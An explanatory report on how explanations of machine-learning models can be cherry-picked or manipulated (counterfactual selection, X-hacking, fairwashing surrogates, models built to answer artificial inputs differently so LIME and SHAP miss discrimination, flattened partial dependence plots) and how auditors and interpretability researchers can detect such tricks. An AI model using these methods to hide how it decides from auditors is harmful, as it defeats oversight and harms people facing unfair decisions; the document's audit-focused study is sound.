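Suppose the bank's rule is to show the explanation that changes the fewest features. Then e1 comes first, and the bank has to tell her that she would have got the loan if she were a man earning €3,000 more. To avoid telling her this, the bank looks for another defensible rule and chooses to show the explanation with the smallest distance instead.

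To compute the distance, the bank rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five candidates is 0 and the highest is 1. A change of gender or job counts as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Incomes run from €25,000 to €35,000, so an extra €3,000 counts as 0.3, and ages run from 30 to 35, so an extra year counts as 0.2:

- e1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
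- e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now e3 comes first. The bank can tell her that she needed a permanent job, €1,000 more and another year of age, and anyone who checks this against the announced rule will find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the bank leaves out the rule it really used. Their definition assumes that the bank fixed its rule without looking at the candidates, and no one can tell from the letter whether it did.

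The distances for e1 and e3 are almost equal, and which comes first depends on the rescaling. If the bank rescaled income over a range of €200,000 and age over 40 years, as it might to cover all its customers, e1 would come first again (1.0001 against 1.0003). The rule "smallest distance" is therefore incomplete until the bank specifies how it measures distance.

Ties also leave room for choice. Candidates e2, e3 and e4 each change three features, so counting changes can't separate them. Hinns and colleagues settle ties by the candidate's number. Any fixed order will do, but if a rule constantly produces ties, the tie-break determines most of the choices and the bank needs a better rule.

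The bank may have a decent reason to leave out e1, since the applicant can't act on advice to be a man. It could announce beforehand that its letters will never suggest a change of gender. Counting changes would then leave e2 and e3 tied, and e2 would come first because it has the lower number. This selection would be honest, but no letter would mention gender even though the model uses it. The bank can make up for this by publishing how many of the candidate explanations change each feature, including those it ruled out, which here would show that three of the five change gender.

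### What an audit can catch

Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor would notice a provider selecting explanations dishonestly. They trained a random forest on the Adult dataset of US census records and ran DiCE with ten random seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person. Their imaginary provider secretly avoided candidates that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship.

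When Bob claimed to choose explanations by smallest distance, the auditor found cherry-picked ones among the first ten people. When he claimed to choose by fewest changes, she found no discrepancies among the first ten people but 8 among the first 100.

Counting changes hid more of Bob's steering because it produces so many ties. If one candidate changes only a person's sex and another changes only their occupation, Bob can pick the second without breaking his stated rule. The 8 cases are therefore those where avoiding the three features forced him to break the rule, and he may have steered many others without breaking it.

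An 8% rate is easy to miss. If the auditor draws n cases at random from a large pool, the chance that she finds nothing wrong is 0.92ⁿ, which is 43% for ten cases. She needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, or 299 if only 1% of the explanations break the rule. If she checks ten cases and finds nothing wrong, she can rule out (with 95% confidence) only rates above about 26%.

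How much a reader can verify about the choice of explanations depends on how much of the process she can rerun. With the model, code, seeds and complete ranking rule, she can check that each explanation ranks first among the candidates the stated procedure produces, but she can't tell whether the provider also tried other procedures and didn't disclose them.

If the provider withholds something, such as the model or a seed, someone checking an explanation has to estimate it. She can then test whether the explanation is consistent with the parts she has, though a mismatch may be due to chance. She can't list all the candidate explanations, because another run of a random method could always produce a new one.

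If she has only the explanations, perhaps because refused applicants have pooled their letters, she can rarely prove anything unless the letters contradict what the bank says about its model. Suppose the bank claims to use a simple linear model of income and gender, but according to the letters, a higher income helps women and hurts men. No such model can do that, so the bank's account must be wrong somewhere.

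Quality scores don't reliably reveal cherry-picking either. Hinns and colleagues compared runs in which DiCE could change any feature with cherry-picked runs in which it could change only non-sensitive ones, pairing the runs by seed. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average and so scored better on sparsity, a standard measure of quality. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and a narrower search sometimes finds one with few changes sooner.

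### Searching for a model with the right explanation

An analyst who can choose the model as well as the explanation has much more freedom to cherry-pick. She can train many models, keep the ones accurate enough to defend, and publish the one with the SHAP values she wanted. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report only those that give a significant result.

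Sharma and colleagues trained a standard random forest on each of 23 public datasets as a baseline and noted its most important feature. For each dataset, they then ran automated model-building software for an hour and looked for models that were more accurate than the baseline but did not have that feature in their top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets. For about another third, nearly every more accurate model left the feature out of its top three. On those datasets, an honest analyst who stopped at the baseline would have published an explanation that few of the more accurate models shared.

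Searching for accuracy and the desired explanation together was much faster. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of these took less than six minutes, including one that took three seconds. The direction of an effect can also change. On a heart disease dataset, several models were more accurate than the baseline and reversed the apparent effect of height.

In 12-hour searches aimed at 92 important features, Sharma and colleagues found no suitable model for 20 of them. The method works when features carry overlapping information. If income and rent tell a model much the same thing, it can rely on either without losing accuracy, but a feature that shares nothing with the others has no substitute. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of the risk for a feature by checking how well the others predict it.

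Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. They suggest that a reviewer with access to the data could train many plausible models, plot the SHAP result from each, and see where the published result falls. A result far out in the tail would be suspicious but not proof of manipulation, since an honest analyst can get one by chance. The check can also miss a dishonest analyst who stops at a result that looks ordinary.

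To avoid picking a favourite model, analysts sometimes average the explanations of many. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, shows that averaging can also hide a choice. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models that tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying how strongly training penalised large weights and which patients it used. The most and least strongly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits of the patients, but was never in the top 50 for weakly penalised models.

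Bensmail then simulated 50 analysts who each averaged over a conventional range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. None reported HMGCS2. Where the analyst had centred the range mainly determined which model the averaged list most resembled, though few would think of that choice as affecting the biology. For 43 of the 50 analysts, the list also mixed genes from the two kinds of model more fully than any model the analyst had fitted.

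Averaging repeated SHAP runs on one model reduces noise, but an average across several models may not describe any of them. A bank's letter has to explain the model that made the decision. A researcher making a claim about the disease should report how often each gene appears across the models, and over what range of settings.

### Fixing the choice in advance

Because audits catch so little afterwards, developers have to give up most of the choice beforehand. Before generating any explanation for publication, the developer should write down:

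- the version of the model, and how the developer selected it;
- the explanation method, its software version and all its settings, including any background data;
- the features that the method may not change;
- how long the search may run, which Hinns and colleagues advise stating in model evaluations or iterations instead of minutes;
- the ranking rule, with its scaling, and the tie-break.

The developer then files this document with someone who can confirm its date, such as an auditor or a public registry. Sharma and colleagues see value in registering plans, as long as they cover all the models and settings the software may search.

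A developer could try a thousand random seeds in private and then declare the one that gives the most flattering explanations as its fixed seed. It is safer for the auditor to supply the seeds after the developer has submitted everything else. Recording separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and dropout is also useful, since Apicella and colleagues found that these affect explanations differently.

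Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of SHAP results over repeated runs instead of a single list. A letter could use the average, and the technical record could give the share of runs in which each feature made the top three. But one of their runs, on 9,000 people, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer with many customers may have to limit the repeated runs to a random sample of them.

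From then on, the software should automatically log every run with its time, settings and output, including failures and runs made "just to check". The developer should publish the total alongside the explanation, for example three methods with 20 seeds each. An explanation from the only run deserves more trust than one chosen from 500. If the rule turns out to be bad, the developer can change it, but should announce the change and show what the old rule would have selected.

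An auditor, rather than the developer, should pick which cases to show. A developer can follow a perfect rule for explaining each decision and still mislead people by choosing which decisions to illustrate. The same is true of the examples in research on a model's internals and of what a dashboard shows by default. The auditor should draw cases at random and add extra cases from any group she is worried about. If a problem affecting 8% of cases would matter, she should draw at least 36 at random, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected case.

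None of this proves that the log is complete. A developer can run the whole search on another computer, find the rule that gives the most convenient answers, and only then start the official record. An auditor who reproduces the published explanation learns that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not what else the developer tried. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on standard rules for each field, such as banking, and Goethals and colleagues want governments to set the rules and give the people affected a say. A common rule might suit some cases badly, but it prevents a bank from writing one to suit itself. It still offers little protection if someone has built the model so that all its explanations look innocent.

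## Recognising explanations built to hide how a model decides

A company can hide how its model decides by publishing a flattering explanation without changing the model, or by altering the model so that standard explanation software produces a flattering explanation. Researchers have done both on public data. Their experiments showed that these methods work and what traces they leave, but did not measure how often companies use them.

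### A surrogate chosen because it looks fair

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company whose customers complain of unfair decisions and demand an explanation. They trained a random forest on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. The shares of men and women predicted to earn that much differed by 13 percentage points. To serve as the explanation, they searched for short lists of rules that agreed with the forest as often as possible while treating the sexes more equally. The list they picked matched the forest for 91% of people and had a gap of 6 points. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by influence put sex second for the forest and last for the rule list. The method worked less well on records of defendants in Florida, where the racial gap was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rules, but the rules matched the model only 75% of the time.

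Explaining a single decision is easier, because the surrogate has to match the model only for that person. From the women whom the forest had predicted to be low earners, the researchers took 2,634 for whom its predictions favoured one sex among the people most similar to them. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her the same prediction and had no gap between the sexes among those similar people.

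Fidelity doesn't expose this, because it counts disagreements regardless of whom they affect. Suppose a model approves 500 of 1,000 men and 370 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 points. A surrogate copies every decision except 70 of the women's refusals, which it turns into approvals. Its gap is 6 points and its fidelity is 96.5%. Unfairness to a small group can be hidden with even fewer disagreements. If the group makes up a tenth of applicants, a surrogate can close a 13-point gap completely by disagreeing with the model about 1.3% of all applicants.

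Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the experiment with four datasets, four kinds of model and four definitions of fairness. They looked for surrogates less than half as unfair as the model. Simple weighted formulas still matched the models' predictions more than 92% of the time on census incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on the Florida defendants.

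Testing such a surrogate on new people, or after the company updated its model, did not reliably expose it. The surrogates did about as well on people the researchers had not used to build them. One that matched a neural network 95% of the time also matched three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how fair a surrogate could be made to look. The auditor sets a minimum fidelity, then searches for the surrogate that meets it with the smallest fairness gap. If that gap is close to zero and the model's own gap is large, a surrogate that looks fair is not evidence that the model is fair.

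They also suspect that fidelity may be low in particular subgroups. In the example with 2,000 applicants, fidelity is 100% for men and 93% for women, and every disagreement makes the model look more favourable to women than it is. A surrogate built in good faith that ignores sex can produce a similar pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove intent, but it is a reason to examine the model's own decisions.

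### A model that answers artificial inputs differently

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running it on altered records, many of which describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that exploited this. The models decided purely by race or sex when a record looked real, but used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. LIME and SHAP were working properly, but they reported that the harmless feature mattered most because they were mostly measuring how the models treated artificial records.

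The researchers tested this on data on 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 American communities with high or low rates of violent crime, and 1,000 German loan applicants. They held back a tenth of each dataset and used it to produce the results.

| Dataset | LIME ranked the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranked race or sex first |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
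| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The models built to fool LIME gave the same output as an openly discriminatory model for every real case in the test. The models built to fool SHAP matched it less often, on 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, because they sometimes misclassified real records as artificial.

SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless rule used two features. The attack then kept race from ranking first for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. SHAP values must add up to a fixed total, and when no single feature accounts for that total, SHAP tends to spread it over several features, including race.

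For the defendants and communities, the harmless features were invented columns unrelated to race. An auditor may notice such a column at the top of every explanation, and she should ask why it is there. For the loans, the harmless feature was the loan rate as a percentage of income, which an auditor would have no reason to question. Running both LIME and SHAP can help, because the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But Krishna and colleagues found that the two methods often disagree about models that were not built to deceive, so a disagreement is weak evidence of deception.

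### A flat plot that hides unequal treatment

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find the value for age 20, the software sets everyone's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record as it was, and averages the outputs. For n people and any age v:

average at age v = (1/n) × [f(v, rest of person 1) + … + f(v, rest of person n)]

In their guidance, American insurance regulators expect insurers that set rates with certain complex models to supply plots of how each input relates to the prediction. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows how an insurer could produce a misleading plot.

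Setting everyone's age to 20 creates records of 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 40 years. Suppose half the records are implausible in this way. The model predicts 0.20 claims a year for plausible 20-year-olds, but someone has altered it to predict 0.04 for the implausible ones, so the average prediction at age 20 is 0.12. If the average is also 0.12 at every other age, the regulator sees a flat line and concludes that age doesn't matter, even though real 20-year-olds are charged premiums based on 0.20 claims a year.

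Xin and colleagues altered a model of claims on about 100,000 French motor insurance records so that the plots for the driver's age and the car's value became nearly flat. They did the same for age and race with a model of reoffending. In both cases, they report, the altered model kept almost all of the original's predictions for real people. The method works only if features are correlated, as age is with driving experience, but the correlation can be weak. In simulated data with correlations of only 0.3, the altered model kept 92% of the predictions. A regulator therefore can't rule out manipulation just because the features are weakly correlated.

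Huang and Hooker, in a 2026 article for the Wharton School, call it "interpretability arbitrage" when the plots satisfy the regulator but the decisions stay the same. They point out that interpretation tools can also mislead when nobody intends it. For example, if a model's predictions rise with age for half the drivers and fall for the other half, a plot of predictions against age can be flat.

Drawing a separate line for each person, instead of only the average, helps reveal manipulation. When Xin and colleagues did this for the reoffending model, the altered version looked clearly abnormal. A chart with only the average and the 10th and 90th percentiles hid most of the problem. They warn that a more careful manipulator might make the individual lines look normal too. Impossible outputs, such as a negative number of claims, are another warning sign, because the values needed to flatten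 the average can fall outside the possible range.

### Whether people believe a misleading explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations change people's minds. Their "domain experts" were 47 law students. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest reported some familiarity. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

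The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They also wrote three high-fidelity explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
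|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students per row, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 9% and 88% is far too large for that. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model. Because they were students answering an online questionnaire with nothing at stake, the percentages may not carry over to judges in a court.

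Six other students could use software to ask questions about the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to be sure, but it makes sense that a misleading explanation works less well when readers choose the questions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity. If postcode perfectly predicted race, a rule based on postcodes could make the same decisions in every subgroup as a model that used race, though approval rates by race would still show the disparity.

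### When the explainer and the reader have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think the problem lies in conflicting interests, not only in particular techniques. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank that refuses a loan to someone who may contest the decision wants an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

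Some researchers argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner checking a bank's explanation has no correct one to compare it with. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the data the method uses for comparison, and can defend each choice as reasonable.

The least obvious of these choices is whose records SHAP compares the applicant with. If the bank explains a woman's refusal by comparing her only with other women, SHAP gives sex a value of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it, because sex never varies in the comparison. The bank can do this without changing the model, and comparing women with women may even sound like good practice. In a toy example from Bordt and colleagues, changing the comparison data moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

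An examiner has to run the model to check whether an explanation fits it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model can also test it directly for discrimination, without the bank's explanation. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are at best redundant in disputes and at worst persuade people that an unjustified decision was objective. They still recommend these explanations for debugging and scientific discovery.

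This argument is convincing for examiners but less so for applicants, who can't run the model and still want to know what to change. It is also weaker against counterfactuals, because an examiner can check one by running the model once, though the bank may have cherry-picked which ones to show. It is strongest against feature attributions, which make no claim as easy to check.

They admit that even an examiner with the code and training data can't show that one reasonable model was the wrong choice and another the right one. If society won't allow companies that much discretion, they say, it has to forbid black boxes for the decision and require models that people can read. But they knew of no research on whether readable models still work when the provider is hostile.

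### How well detection works

Some researchers are more hopeful. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations substantially reduced the average number of times an auditor had to run a model, although the worst cases still required many runs. It leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so the result applies to honest companies and doesn't answer Bordt and colleagues' argument.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) offers a defence against the kind of attack Slack and colleagues devised. The defence looks for artificial inputs that get unusual answers, flags the model as suspicious and corrects the explanation. In the paper's experiments, it detected the attacks and recovered the features the model actually relied on. SHAP was easier to protect than LIME because its artificial inputs are more realistic. However, the defence addresses only one weakness, and a bank could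 still mislead people by choosing its comparison data or publishing a fair-looking surrogate.

A company can also give the auditor false decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests for inconsistencies that these leave behind. On census data, the test had an 80% chance of catching a company that changed answers at random and a 57% chance of catching one that shifted the scores.

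An auditor or a group of customers can check whether explanations are made up by collecting decisions with their explanations and looking for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that any general test of this kind can require an enormous number of decisions and explanations, especially when the model uses many features and each explanation covers only a small region.

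Two explanations can contradict each other only if they cover some of the same cases. As a rough calculation, suppose each explanation covers only people within a region spanning a tenth of each feature's range. If the features are independent and evenly spread, the chance that a second person falls in the first person's region is one in ten for one feature and one in ten billion for ten features. Real people are more alike, so the real chance is higher, but a bank could still invent explanations for thousands of customers without contradicting itself.

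The proof is about checking explanations against one another and doesn't prevent an auditor from measuring the decisions themselves. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe a further limit in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. To know whether a model's reasoning is fair, an auditor has to know what would have happened if an applicant had belonged to another group. Her race may have affected where she lives and what she earns, and records alone don't show which of these would have changed if her race had been different. The auditor has to make assumptions about causes that no post-hoc method can supply.

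### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor should first ask to run the model herself, on records she chooses, without telling the company which are tests. She should also ask for the source code. Xin and colleagues assume that regulators can't read the code, and Bordt and colleagues think code review could in principle expose deliberate attacks. If the code has a component that separates real records from artificial ones, the company would need a very good reason for including it.

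Most of her tests should use real cases, because the altered models still discriminate on those. She should draw past applicants at random from the bank's records, run them through the model and compare the results with the decisions those people actually received. Without that comparison, the bank could show her a less discriminatory model than the one it uses. If the bank has updated its model since those decisions, she needs the version it was using when it made them.

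She can use those decisions to calculate each group's approval rate. With 200 men and 200 women, she can measure a gap like 50% versus 37% to within about ten percentage points, and with 750 of each, to within about five. A gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debts, so she should then compare people whose finances are similar.

Equal rates don't prove fairness either. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one. The auditor can look for this by comparing the model's scores for closely matched real people, as well as its final decisions.

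If the company has published a surrogate, she should ask for its fidelity in each subgroup, and how many people the surrogate approves and the model refuses, and the reverse. For SHAP values, she should ask whose records the company used for comparison, then recalculate a sample of the values with records from all applicants. For partial dependence plots, she should ask for every individual line that went into the average. If the company won't let her run the model, she can't confirm any of its explanations, and her report should describe them as the company's unverified claims.

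## Testing claims about a model's internals against chance

Even honest developers with full access to a network can believe they have found something in it that isn't there. They mostly look for features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as the pattern for Texas that Anthropic found in Claude. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together do a job, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin. A large model has so many parts, and researchers can compare them with so many concepts, that some will match by chance.

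### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan tests thousands of spots, and the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 positive results.

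*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a copy of the language model BERT that had learned nothing, because all its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were set at random. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found many patterns of activity that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. They also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a network's activity. The probe identified the sentiment of new sentences more often than guessing would.

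The experimenters deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they expect that few or none of the correlations would survive it. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the information it found was really there. Words such as "awful" and "wonderful" went into the network, and random layers scramble words without erasing them, so the probe could learn to unscramble them. Someone who saw only the probe's accuracy might conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

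The paper distinguishes four ways in which a finding about a network's internals can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researchers did not correct for running many tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
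- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a probe can read sentiment from the activity, and the researchers report that the network uses sentiment.

The untrained BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can address the estimation error, and a comparison with an untrained network exposes much of the mismatch.

### How much the trained network adds

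A null model is a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism. The simplest one is the same network with random weights. In an invented example, a developer trains a probe that reads sentiment from its model's activity with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and announces that the model has learned to recognise sentiment. The developer then trains the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights and gets 70%.

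- 78 − 50 = 28 points above guessing
- 70 − 50 = 20 points that a random network also provides
- 78 − 70 = 8 points that need the trained network

A reader who sees only the 78% will credit training with 28 points, when it accounts for 8.

Even the 8 points could be luck, since one random network may score higher than another. The developer should therefore test many of them and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

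If none of 100 random networks reaches 78%, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, and the 8 points are unlikely to be due to chance. If 12 of them reach it, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, and the developer has no good evidence that training added anything the probe can detect. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them reaches 78%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test on real models, with 100 random copies each time. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and would remain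 even if the layers were random.

The right null model depends on the claim. A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity on their names. Probes on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to words before any layer processes them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. With random layers on top of the trained embeddings, the figure fell to about 38%. With trained layers it rose slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead. Randomising only the layers tests whether they add geographical information. To test whether the model as a whole learned any geography, the developer would have to randomise the embeddings too, because they are also a product of training.

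### Interpretable components in random networks

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. If a map hardly changes when the network loses everything it has learned, it can't show what the network learned. Rudin's husky example has a similar defect, because the map explaining the label "transverse flute" is nearly the same as the map explaining "husky".

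The same question now arises for sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding features in language models. At each layer, a language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and most of those numbers play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of directions from a much larger dictionary:

list ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is how strongly that direction is active. For any one word, nearly all the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each direction has a meaning people can understand, such as legal terms or expressions of kindness.

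In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of those models. For 100 components of each autoencoder, they had a language model describe what the component responded to, then measured how well the description predicted its activity on other text. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, though the gap was larger for the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained network noise instead of words, and the scores fell to near chance.

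The scores therefore measure something real, but what they measure may be a property of language. Any particular word is absent from most sentences, so text is already sparse before a network processes it. Heap and colleagues used toy examples to show that a random network can preserve or even increase this sparsity, but they did not determine which happens in language models.

They also found a difference that the scores did not capture. In random networks, components tended to respond to a single word or a few words. In trained networks, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title fits the evidence better because it identifies the metrics as the problem.

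### Random parts in the autoencoder

Another way to run the comparison is to keep the trained network and randomise the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this after first testing autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and made every data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder and measured how well each one reconstructed the data:

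explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the data)

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds scored about 0.71 for reconstruction, where 1 is perfect. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all of the features they found were common. The rarest features appeared in about three data points per million, so missing them barely affected the average error. A developer looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour therefore cannot rely on a good reconstruction score.

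When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them. One of the other three autoencoders found only 3 out of 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. The choice of autoencoder can therefore greatly affect how many features are found, at least on artificial data.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions. In one, the directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points. In the third, the part that decides when each component is active stayed random. The main results came from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

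| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Best handicapped version |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict a component's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one component | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the last measure, the researchers might try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

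These results may be less damaging than they look. The right-hand column takes the best score among the handicapped versions on each measure, and no single version did so well on all of them. The 0.69 came from completely fixed directions, which scored only 0.55 on changing facts. The 0.73 came from directions that could move a little.

Those directions could also change more than "a little" suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so a direction could combine 0.8 of its starting point with 0.6 of something it had learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction is very unlikely to line up closely with a true feature, but it can point partly towards one. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most about 0.31, the score for changing facts fell only to 0.68. Most of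 the performance, though not all, therefore remains with very little learning.

The ordinary autoencoders also usually did better than the random baselines. Across two language models, they scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts. It is more accurate to call the random baselines close behind than equal. Even so, a score of 0.90 is weak evidence of real features when an autoencoder with largely random directions scores 0.87.

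### What can be said for sparse autoencoders

Neither group concludes that autoencoders are useless. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate them, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found differences between trained and random networks. In one, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. In the other, description scores distinguished trained one-layer language models from random ones.

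The tests may be too noisy to show a real advantage. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran standard tests on a single autoencoder, changing only the random seed. On the test of identifying a concept from one component, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although they averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. On the test of descriptions, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real.

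Chanin advises researchers to stop using two other tests, SCR and TPP. At some settings, autoencoders scored worse on them with more training. Chanin also used the true features of artificial data to build a perfect autoencoder, which SCR ranked below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. The most reliable test was a version of concept identification that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, but it still had difficulty separating similar autoencoders.

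If a test can't distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones, it can't show that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones. This partly defends autoencoders, but a developer still can't cite such a test as proof that a feature is real. The developer needs evidence about that particular feature, such as how the model's output changes when someone alters the feature.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

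Experiments that change a network's activity are stronger evidence than correlations, but they can support more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1.

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. Here, A alone passes because switching off B doesn't change the output. B alone also passes, and so do A and B together. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are equally simple. The same problem arose earlier with the applicant who had high debts and a new job, since either fact was enough to refuse her.

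A different experiment settles which explanation is right. The researchers set the input to 0, force one part of the model to 1, and compare the output with what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Matches normal runs | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |
| The network itself | | 1 | 1 |

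Only "A and B" is right every time. In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which experiments will separate the candidate explanations, and backup parts may become active only when something else fails. If several explanations remain, an honest report includes all of them. A developer who publishes only one has chosen it without evidence that it is better than the others, like the bank with five counterfactuals.

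Testing against more random networks won't solve this problem, because both circuits are real. The same paper cites exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour. Autoencoders have a related weakness. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain the same autoencoder with a different seed. Some of the rest may be real, but a developer shouldn't present a feature from a single run as one of the model's basic building blocks.

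### Two illusions

To find out what a neuron or a feature means, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and look for a common theme. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that for single neurons in BERT, the theme can depend on which dataset the texts come from. Suppose a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Its top examples might all concern sport in a collection of news articles, but all be insults in a collection of novels. Each set would suggest a clear meaning while showing only part of the neuron's behaviour. To avoid this, researchers can repeat the search on very different texts and include examples that activate the neuron only moderately.

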